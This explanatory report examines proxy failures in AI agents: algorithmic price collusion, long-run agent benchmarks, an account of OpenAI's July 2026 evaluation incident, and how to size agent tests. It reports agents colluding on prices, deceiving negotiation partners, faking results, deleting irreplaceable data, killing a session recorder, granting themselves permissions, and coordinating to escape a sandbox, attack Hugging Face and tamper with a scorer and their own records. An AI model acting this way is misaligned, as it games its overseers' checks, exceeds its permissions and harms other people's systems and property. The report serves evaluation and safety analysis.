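The outcome also depends on how the language model is used, not only on the wording of its instructions. Bichler and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, the agent received the full record of both firms' prices and chose a new price every period. Two such agents kept prices high even when their products were identical. In the second, the agent received only a summary of how profitable its own prices had been, and every 25 periods it chose how often to charge each price. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive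 level. Some sellers might choose the second method simply because it is cheaper to run.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that differences between the agents weakened tacit collusion. Most earlier studies used two identical sellers, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* points out, so they may overstate the risk in markets with many different sellers. However, Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the two firms used different pricing agents. In some of Bichler's mixed markets, one agent held its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less. The first agent occasionally cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Prices never settled, but both firms' prices could stay above cost.

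### Profit as a proxy for serving customers

These cases are proxy failures only if the target is how well the market serves its customers, as it might be for a competition authority. If the target is the owner's profit, no proxy failed, because the algorithms were meant to earn profit and did. Profit is usually a reasonable proxy for service to customers, because a firm in a competitive market earns more by offering a better price or product. When algorithms learn that cutting prices doesn't raise profit, high profit no longer indicates that customers are being served well.

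The table uses Calvano's model to calculate the size of the gap, comparing the competitive outcome with one in which both firms charge 1.78. Buyers' benefit is the value they get from the market beyond what they pay, in the same units as profit.

| | Competitive price | Both charge 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.78 |
| Profit of each firm | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Potential customers who buy from neither firm | 6% | 17% |
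| Buyers' benefit | 0.715 | 0.440 |

Each firm's profit rises by 45 percent, while buyers' benefit falls by 38 percent. Buyers lose about $1.37 for every dollar the firms gain, partly because some people who would have bought at the lower price don't buy at the higher one.

An auditor who checked one algorithm at a time would miss this, because each algorithm's prices are a good response to the other's and there is almost nothing to correct in either. In Germany, economists detected the rise in margins only because the government had required every petrol station to publish its prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the case as a failure of several systems acting together. It cites a version of the study from 2020, three years after the software became widely available.

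The problem is hard to correct because, according to Clark and Ershov, a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law in most countries. They suggest that authorities test suspect algorithms in simulated markets and flag those that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues make a similar proposal, but their experiment with new partners shows how such a test could go wrong. If an authority took one algorithm out of its market and tested it briefly against one it had not faced before, it would find a profit gain of about 20 percent, compared with 85 percent for the original pair. The authority would have to test algorithms that actually compete with each other, or give the new pair time to learn. For language-model agents, a few hundred periods may be enough, but the test would have to reproduce their instructions, the price history given to each agent and how often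 each sets a price.

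## Tests that run AI agents for long periods

Most tests of AI agents are much shorter than the jobs companies want agents to do. Slides from a talk at AI Engineer (2026) by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, list well-known tests at 10 to 175 turns and the company's own simulated business at 2,000. An agent may do worse over 2,000 turns because its mistakes accumulate or it loses track of its instructions, and its score should then fall. A long run can also end with a high score despite bad work, which is a proxy failure.

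### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Each job is easy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the agent's final net worth (cash plus unsold stock).

The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in the worst of its five runs, it sold nothing. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, so its attempts to restock the machine failed. It then declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

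On average, every model's sales eventually stopped, after 102 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35 days for Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3-mini did well at first, but its net worth then levelled off and finally fell, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. The final score also understates a collapse, because an agent that does nothing loses only $200 in 100 days.

Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a model's context window (the limited amount of text it can read at once) filled and when a run went wrong. In most of these runs, the software gave the model only the last 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A sudden breakdown at the limit is therefore unlikely. Facts dropping out of the window could still have caused slower harm, although the agents could save notes.

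Newer models seem to collapse less often. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) tested five models from late 2026, each of which managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days in three separate runs. The machines shared one warehouse, and the agents paid for every visit to restock a machine. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a simple program with fixed rules for ordering and pricing.

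In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly on days 136 to 165 than on days 16 to 45. Conditions in the simulation had changed, so this doesn't prove that the agents got worse, but some of them clearly weren't learning from experience. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, then corrected the mistake. Five days later it made the same four requests. In one run, Kimi K3 bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, although the warehouse already held more than 2,000 units of one product that wasn't selling.

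The results also show why a single operating figure can be a poor proxy for good management. The last column gives the profit lost by not charging the best price for the products on the shelf.

| | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Stock wasted | Lost through pricing (yuan per machine per day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 |
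| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and lost the least through pricing, but finished second to last. It stocked so little that its machines were empty on a quarter of machine-days, and an empty machine has no stock to waste or misprice. A company that chose its agent by either measure would have picked one that earned less than a quarter as much as the best.

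### Weeks of replayed events

*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks where they have to wait for most of the run and act at the right moment. The researchers replayed several weeks of real news, market prices and social media posts from after March 1, 2026, and gave eight models eight tasks, such as sending a daily digest or raising an alert before a market moves. A simulated clock moves forward only when the agent chooses to wait.

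In one run, a Claude Haiku agent delivered its daily digests normally for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing ones on the final day. A seven-day test would have found nothing wrong. Whether this is a proxy failure depends on the grader. ReLiveGym gives credit only for digests that arrive on time, so the score fell when the daily deliveries stopped. A grader that only counted digests could have given the run nearly full marks.

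Other runs went badly from the start. When agents had to predict which Reddit posts would become popular, they usually chose at the beginning how long to sleep between checks and kept to it. The typical interval changed by less than an hour from week to week. One run that checked every 12 hours scored 5.5 out of 100, while runs with the same model that checked every six hours scored 38. Because a few days of testing could expose this mistake, the researchers started three copies of the agent, accepted results only from whichever had done best so far, and dropped weaker copies on days 2 and 7. For GPT-5.6-luna, with the agent choosing its own sleep times, the average score rose from 43 to 49. Across all the set-ups they tried, the method cost about 60 percent more.

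On every task, results varied more between repeated runs of the same model and software than between different models or different software. A single long run therefore gives little information about the next one. Jin and colleagues ran each combination only three to six times, so they would usually have missed a failure that occurs in one run out of 20, such as an agent sleeping through three weeks.

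### How much compounding explains

Simple compounding predicts that a run of n steps, each with success probability p, will succeed with probability p^n. This assumes that any mistake ruins the run. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) compared this kind of prediction with 23,392 runs of ten openly available models on 396 tasks. With basic agent software, average success was 76 percent on tasks that take a person up to five minutes, 51 percent on tasks that take 30 minutes to two hours, and 52 percent on longer tasks.

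Eight of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested did better on long tasks than compounding predicts, although they conclude that reliability falls faster than that. They treat a long task as roughly four short ones in a row. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8 percent of short tasks, so it should have completed 0.758^4, or 33 percent, of the long ones, but it completed only 22 percent. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model completed 63 percent of the long tasks, compared with a predicted 30 percent.

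The factor of four is approximate, because human working time is a poor predictor of how many steps an agent needs. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions, while a coding task of the same length takes 15 to 25. Consistent with this, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for coding between the shortest and longest tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

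Judging each step separately avoids this problem. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in coding, computer use and science. The coding and computer use runs had labels marking every step as right or wrong. The fourth row of the table applies the compounding formula to the paper's figures, and the other rows are measurements.

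| | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of a mistake after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average length of a run | 28 steps | 33 steps |
| Chance of no mistakes in a run of that length | 43% | 17% |
| Runs solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

If agents never recovered from mistakes, they would solve 43 percent of the coding tasks. Counting recoveries raises this to 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.72, or about 84 percent. For computer use, the same calculation raises the figure from 17 to only 32 percent. Simple compounding, which assumes no recovery, is therefore a fair first estimate for computer use but far too pessimistic for coding, where agents often fix their mistakes after a failed test or an error message. With good feedback, success may level off in longer runs instead of falling towards zero, though more steps also mean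 more mistakes to recover from.

The formula also does not account for how mistakes cluster. At the measured rates, a streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in coding and 2.4 in computer use. If mistakes were independent, the average streak would be barely longer than one step.

Mistakes would cluster somewhat even if none caused the next, because hard tasks produce more mistakes throughout. If agents got 1 percent of steps wrong in half of the runs and 20 percent wrong in the other half, a mistake would be twice as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one, because the wrong step probably came from a hard task. But Rahman and colleagues measured ratios of 14 in coding and 11 in computer use, which differences in difficulty alone are unlikely to explain. They also found that in 38.5 percent of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one.

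### Lost instructions and goal drift

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made tasks longer by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks into one. They measured length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude models, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, became the main causes of failure as tasks got longer. An AI model labelled the causes, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs, although a run could have several causes.

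An agent can disregard an instruction that is still in its context. When the record of a run got too long, ReLiveGym's software discarded the oldest parts but always kept the original instruction, so the agent that slept for three weeks was still receiving the instruction to deliver a daily digest. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes how many steps a task needs, how much text the model can read at once, and whether information survives from one session to the next, which people often confuse. A larger context window helps only with the second. Saved notes don't necessarily help either. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a notepad and showed them its contents at every step, but this did not improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks.

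Goal drift, the gradual departure from an assigned goal, is harder to measure than forgetting. One ReLiveGym agent decided to "wait until more comments are settled before notification", and so missed notifications it should have sent. It apparently put certainty ahead of promptness, which looks like drift, but it could also have misunderstood the task from the start, and completion scores can't show which happened.

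Shen (2026), in *Neither Layer Alone*, proposes testing whether an agent notices when a goal has expired or new information contradicts it. The test would count the invalid goals the agent catches and the valid ones it wrongly abandons. In Shen's example, an agent has a saved instruction to email a supplier after confirming approval. If someone has since withdrawn the approval but the saved note doesn't mention it, the agent sees the same text as before and can't know that it should stop. The agent has still followed its goal, and the fault lies in what the surrounding software saved. The paper offers no measurements, so how common either problem is remains unknown.

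### High scores that hide damage

The clearest proxy failures come from runs that the grader passes. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computing, but the grader counted the task as solved. Another agent shut down the process that was recording its session and also passed.

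An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task. Three-quarters were irreversible, and in 97 percent of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many happened late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed up resources to keep going. A search for suspicious commands missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the full record. Reading it also revealed agents that faked success, for example by writing placeholder results or forging a passed check. Faking was most common in open-ended scientific tasks, which had no automatic check to expose it.

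The 65 actions include some from failed runs, so they can't be used to calculate how often passing runs caused harm. They are few for 2,518 runs, but at the same rate a company that starts 100,000 runs a day would have about 2,600 such actions a day.

Code can also deteriorate while it keeps passing tests. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over three to eight rounds. In each round the agent extends its earlier program and never sees the tests. They measured two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten possible paths through them. Such functions are hard to change safely.

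Erosion increased in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. From the first round to the last, the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, while the pass rate on the main hidden tests of new features fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 percent. A manager watching that pass rate would have seen little of the decline in code quality. Erosion also increased in 53 percent of 473 human-written projects, but it grew about five times faster in the agents' code.

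A stricter score counts only the rounds in which the code passes every test, including those from earlier rounds. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, managed this in only 14.8 percent of rounds, and no model solved a whole problem. Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a test that chains an agent's work across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent. Rerunning the old tests is therefore a better proxy for working software than testing only the newest feature.

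It is less certain that the declining quality caused the failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid sloppy code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Cleaner code might help after 80 rounds, when somebody has to change a function that has kept growing, but eight rounds are too few to tell. Each round began with a new conversation, so a full context window can't explain a decline that continues from one round to the next.

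In business simulations, a high balance can hide bad conduct. Vending-Bench Arena has several agents run competing vending machines for a simulated year and lets them email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers, broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. It once recognized that price fixing might be illegal but later made similar arrangements.

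The balance is a failed proxy if the owner wanted a business that was both profitable and honest. It is less clearly a failed proxy for the goal the agent was given, which was to make as much money as possible. People who bluff in games can also be honest in business, so the results don't establish how the same model would treat real customers.

### How quickly the results date

METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, mostly in software.

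The collapses in the first Vending-Bench runs, from February 2025, are therefore poor evidence about current models. The ReLiveGym results are more recent, but the researchers left out some stronger models because of their cost. Khanal and colleagues used older open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which completed 2 percent of the long tasks.

METR's measure uses a 50 percent success rate, which is far below the reliability that a business needs. If failures occur at a constant rate, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks will complete 95 percent of tasks only when they take about two hours. The measure also records only whether the model finishes the task, so it would not register an experiment deleted along the way.

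Models' conduct has improved less steadily than their capability. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its recent predecessors but earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 negotiated deceptively, as earlier models had, and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence of how the next will behave.

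Results also depend on the software around the model. In ReLiveGym, Gemini-3.5-flash-lite delivered every daily digest on time when a scheduler woke it. On two tasks that required a web browser, agents that chose their own sleep times sometimes skipped whole days, and a scheduler worked better. But the scheduler made forecasting worse, because agents woke more often and kept moving their predictions closer to certainty. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, found the same pattern of unnoticed and uncorrected mistakes with four kinds of agent software. Better software can prevent some failures, such as skipped days, without making the agent better at noticing its mistakes.

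### What simulated time leaves out

A Vending-Bench run simulates months of business in five to ten hours, so the agent works with one version of the model and one set of tools throughout. A real agent that runs for a year will probably go through several updates. Shen argues that an update can make an agent worse even if its saved notes and tools stay the same, because the new model may interpret them differently. In ReLiveGym, the clock stops while the model is thinking, so taking too long to answer doesn't affect the agent's results.

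Replayed events don't react to what the agent does. In ReLiveGym, a market price follows its recorded path whether or not the agent raises an alert. Simulated customers do react, but only in ways the designers chose. AutoVend's demand model reproduced total sales in real records to within 0.7 percent, but its designers assumed how buyers respond to price and did not check that assumption against data. The profit each agent lost through pricing depends on it.

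Agents may also behave differently because they suspect they are in a simulation. When Claude Opus 4.8 turned down dishonest schemes, it often reasoned about what punishments the simulation might include. It might not show the same restraint in a real business where it saw no risk of punishment. Conversely, an agent that thinks no real person will suffer may behave worse in the test than in a real shop.

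Real trials avoid some of these problems. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by AI, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. Futurism describes another trial, in a newspaper's offices, where an agent that started with $1,000 ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Claude Opus 4.6 later did very well in a simulated year, but that doesn't show how it would have dealt with the journalists in the newspaper trial. However, a year-long real trial would end after several newer models had come out. Like most of the simulations, real trials also involve only a few agents at a time, far fewer than were in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation incident.

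## The investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation incident

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to measure how well two of its models could attack software. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out of their test environment, broke into the company's systems and tried to tamper with records of their own work, without any person telling them to.

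The incident happened during a test, but the number of agents and the length of their runs were closer to real use than in most agent tests. OpenAI published a technical report in August. On the same day, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 records of individual runs.

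### The score and the skill

The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each one specifies a weakness in a program, which the agent must exploit to obtain hidden data. The number of correct answers is a proxy for the model's skill, and it stops measuring that skill when an agent gets the data in some other way.

Before the incident, 198 of the tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked through the intended weakness. That would be at least 270 tasks, about 70 more than the number that no OpenAI model had solved. If the estimate is right, models had already been getting credit for tasks that can't be solved as intended, and the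 score overstated their skill even before July.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the published version of the benchmark also checks how an agent obtained its answer. The agents assumed that OpenAI's version did the same, so they spent days trying to get past a check that it didn't have. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, points out that they had read the documentation correctly and that OpenAI's system differed from it.

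Interest in the scorer was the main reason for the attack. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed this interest, and for about 60 it seemed to be the main motive. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' runs. An AI model assigned these motives, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check them carefully.

Checking how an agent got its answer would normally make the score a better proxy, but in this incident just expecting such a check gave the agents a reason to target the scorer.

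The score itself may not have gone up. Many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running early on July 12, probably before they could submit their answers, and OpenAI says the effort did not improve the score. Training provides clearer cases in which a proxy stayed high while the target got worse.

### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of its training runs. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It obtained the original anyway, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent that lacked a function it needed gave itself unauthorized permissions and was also rewarded. During one of the training runs for the research model that drove the attack, agents probed beyond the bounds of their tasks more and more often. Unauthorized communication between agents stayed about as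 common, but serious cases, such as sharing data, increased sharply.

Impossible tasks make this worse as training grows. An agent that follows the rules can't earn the reward for solving such a task, so every rewarded attempt uses an unintended route. With more attempts, more of them earn the reward this way, and the model learns from each one. OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

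The company had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack used this model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

### The effect of numbers and time

OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning effort were more likely to take part in the communication. Some agents were allowed far more than customers get. In the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, the first unauthorized messages appeared about 20 hours after the earliest agents started, and the attack gained momentum only after more than three days. A one-day test with the same number of agents would have shown the communication but not the attack.

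Wijk and colleagues judged that the group of agents reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. One reason is that an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so only other agents can use what the scoring reveals, if the information reaches them. Some agents with little of their budget left agreed to risk failing their own tasks to find something out for the others. Nobody tested the judgment by giving one agent as much computing power as the whole group had.

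The number of agents can matter when they share discoveries. For example, suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of making each one. The table gives the chance that the attack becomes possible.

| Number of agents | All isolated | Sharing discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.003% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.03% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |

An isolated agent has to make all three discoveries itself, which happens once in a million runs. When agents share their discoveries, the group has to make each one only once. Testers running 30 agents would usually find nothing, whether or not the agents share.

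The record fits this picture fairly well. According to Graber, about a dozen agents made the important discoveries, roughly a hundred reproduced them, and several hundred used the results. He also built a mathematical model of the decision to join. In its basic version, no agent attacks unless the agents' estimate of the probability that the scorer checks their methods is above

h / (h + s + gN),

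where h is the perceived risk of attacking, s is how much one attacker could do to defeat the check, g is how much each further agent adds, and N is the largest number of agents in the group. If h is 1, s is 0.5 and g is 0.001, the threshold is about 63 percent for 100 agents and 37 percent for 1,200. A larger group would therefore attack on weaker suspicions.

When Graber compared the model with the record, however, he ended up with a version in which the agents affect one another's decisions only indirectly, through public discoveries that make attacking look more worthwhile. The model doesn't explain how those discoveries arise. On this account, a large population matters mainly because it is more likely to include the few agents that make the discoveries.

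### Whether a smaller test would have shown it

Some of the behaviour appears in very small tests. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers gave 35 agents a task without the key they needed. All 35 read other agents' posts on a shared channel, and 11 asked for the key, the first of them 62 seconds after the first agent started. But the channel was listed in the agents' configuration, so they didn't have to discover that they could communicate.

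In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) tested four of the behaviours separately, running each model 64 times per behaviour with simulated companions. Some behaviours appeared often, but the models rarely asked other agents for help unless told in their instructions that they had been trained to collaborate, which made such requests much more frequent. Results also varied between versions of the same model. In one setting, GLM 5.2 considered other agents in only 2 percent of runs, even after seeing obvious signs of them, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92 percent.

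A test of 64 runs can easily miss a rare behaviour that would appear repeatedly among 10,000 agents. Slocum and colleagues elicited all four behaviours with an automated search, but they knew what to look for, and most of the effort went into the rare one. Standard alignment tests don't cover most of these behaviours, so a developer in June would have had little reason to run the search.

Long interaction can create similar pressure between just two agents. *PROVE* (2026) describes a pair that check each other's work over ten episodes. Each may approve the other's work only after reading the full log, but the log is too long to send. An agent that follows the rule and rejects the work is repeatedly told that it was wrong. A one-episode test would show the agent following the rule, but not how it responds after several such corrections.

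A small test could therefore have shown that agents were willing to cooperate without permission, if its designers had thought to give them the chance, but probably not how much several hundred agents could accomplish in three days.

### The signs in May and June

OpenAI already had evidence of the communication from its own training and evaluation runs.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
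| Mid-May | Agents in training began to leave one another requests | None recorded |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent communicating, and some unauthorized internet access | The runs continued |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to agents communicating during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and closed the known weaknesses; cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
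| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | An alert exposed an attack on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and connected the two attacks |

The leaders in charge of detection and response in early July didn't know about the communication or didn't grasp its significance, so they treated the outage as a security fault and repaired the service. They left the models unchanged, including the research model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were communicating and reaching the internet. Its agents were exchanging messages again the day after the tests resumed.

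*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls the failure to escalate these observations the biggest and most alarming of the company's mistakes. It also notes that OpenAI's blog post says some early signs "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face on July 11, and about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May. A separate attack on OpenAI itself triggered the alert that led to the discovery, so the company might have taken much longer without that attack.

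OpenAI shut down the research model and related models in late July. It is also expanding the use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward the agent for reporting a broken task. This changes the proxy, because an agent can now get some reward on an impossible task without cheating.

OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It made this claim after studying what had gone wrong, which makes the signs easier to recognize. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that a monitor that can detect a problem in one run may not produce useful alerts across millions. If 1 in 1,000 harmless runs triggered an alarm, a million harmless runs would produce 1,000 false alarms.

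### How rare the conditions were

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. OpenAI had also turned off safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments on the same benchmark, the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the tendency to attack systems outside the task more than 100-fold.

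The LessWrong essay agrees that the combination is unlikely at present but argues that it was not a coincidence. Large collections of tasks will always include some broken ones, companies train agents to persist because persistence is useful, and a persistent agent with an impossible task has a reason to seek help. This is a good objection. Three independent conditions that each occur in 1 run in 100 would coincide in one run in a million, but if the first tends to bring about the other two, all three may coincide almost as often as the first occurs.

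OpenAI's timeline supports the objection. The agents that first asked others for help in May were working on ordinary training tasks, not a cybersecurity benchmark. One of those tasks required a missing protein file. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also broke into real systems during tests. Those reports make break-ins look less unusual, but they don't show that hundreds of agents often cooperate in a break-in.

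The 100-fold reduction is substantial, but the number of remaining attacks depends on the number of runs. If 1 percent of runs under test conditions included attacks on outside systems, 0.01 percent would include them with the product's settings. A million similar runs a day would still include 100 attacks. Most customers don't set impossible hacking tasks, so the real number should be much lower, though OpenAI hasn't published a figure for ordinary use.

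Wijk and colleagues can't determine how rare the incident was. They agree that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, but OpenAI's terms excluded investigating whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose in training. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the records, and it made errors they didn't catch for some time.

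OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say they noted anything else important that it removed. They took no payment, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions.

The choice of records matters most for questions of scale, because OpenAI selected them mainly by searching for agents that had used the shared channel. The investigators could see that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active there around the time of the attack joined in, but not how many of the tens of thousands of other agents had looked for a way to cheat and given up, or had never tried.

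## How to test agents that will run for months in large numbers

Suppose a software company wants to rent out an office agent that answers email, arranges meetings, keeps supplier records and pays invoices. It plans to run 10,000 copies for 90 days, each in a different office. If each copy handles 40 tasks a day, the deployment comes to 900,000 agent-days and 36 million tasks. The company's proxy is the completion rate, the share of tasks that the agent marks as done and nobody reopens. The company's target is correct office work that does no damage elsewhere. To compare costs, assume that an agent-day costs $20 and an hour of expert time costs $60.

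### Checking real outcomes on a sample

Each week, the company can draw 400 completed tasks at random and have experts find out what actually happened, such as whether the money reached the right supplier. At 15 minutes a task, this costs about $77,000 over 90 days. If 6 percent of the tasks are wrong, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall in the share of correct work from 94 to 88 percent while the completion rate stays at 97 percent.

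The experts have to read the full record of each task. Rahman and colleagues found that a search for suspicious commands would miss most unsafe actions.

A random sample often misses rare mistakes. A mistake that occurs in 1 task out of 10,000 would appear in only 4 percent of the weekly samples, although the deployment would contain 3,600 of them. The company can improve its chances by checking more of the tasks where a mistake would do the most damage. If 2 percent of tasks involve payments or deletions, a random sample of 400 will include about eight of them. Checking 200 of these and 200 ordinary tasks takes the same number of checks and covers 25 times as many payments and deletions. The company can then estimate the overall error rate by weighting the rates for the two groups by 0.02 and 0.98, though the margin of error widens to about 3.2 points.

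### How large a test the company needs

The size of the test depends on K, the number of serious failures, such as paying a fraudulent invoice, that the company could tolerate in the whole deployment. The tolerable rate is K per 900,000 agent-days. By the rule of three, a test without failures has to last 3 × 900,000/K agent-days to rule out a higher rate. The test must therefore be 3/K times as large as the deployment.

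| Failures tolerated in the deployment | Agent-days without a failure | Cost of running the agents |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3,000 | $60,000 |
| 90 | 30,000 | $600,000 |
| 9 | 300,000 | $6 million |
| 3 | 900,000 | $18 million |

In the last row, the test is as large as the deployment itself. Testing alone can't give this much assurance at a reasonable cost.

The company could get 30,000 agent-days from 30,000 copies that run for one day or from 333 copies that run for 90. The two are equivalent only if the failure is equally likely every day. If it never happens before day 60, the one-day copies can't show it. The long runs are worse at catching faults that depend on a decision that shapes a whole run, as when an agent in ReLiveGym slept for three weeks. The company then has 333 trials instead of 30,000, and a clean result is still compatible with 90 faulty copies among the 10,000.

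If one failure occurs, the company needs about 47,000 agent-days instead of 30,000 for the same assurance. If it changes the agent to fix the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that uses this missing information. To forecast how often the office agent will send a confidential file to an outsider, the company would follow these steps:

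1. Draw 1,000 tasks at random from the kind of work the agent will do.
2. Run each task many times and record p, the share of runs in which the agent sends the file.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of tasks that score at least as high. This share is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
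5. Fit a straight line to the ten points, extend it to 1 in 100,000 or beyond, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, predicts this straight line for a broad class of distributions. On the line, each tenfold increase in the number of tasks multiplies the riskiest task's ln p by the same fraction. Suppose the tenth-riskiest task has a p of 0.1 percent and the riskiest a p of 1 percent. Then ln p goes from −6.9 to −4.6, a factor of two-thirds, and each further tenfold increase in tasks multiplies it by two-thirds again.

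| Riskiest task out of | Chance of failure in one run |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 25.5% (forecast) |

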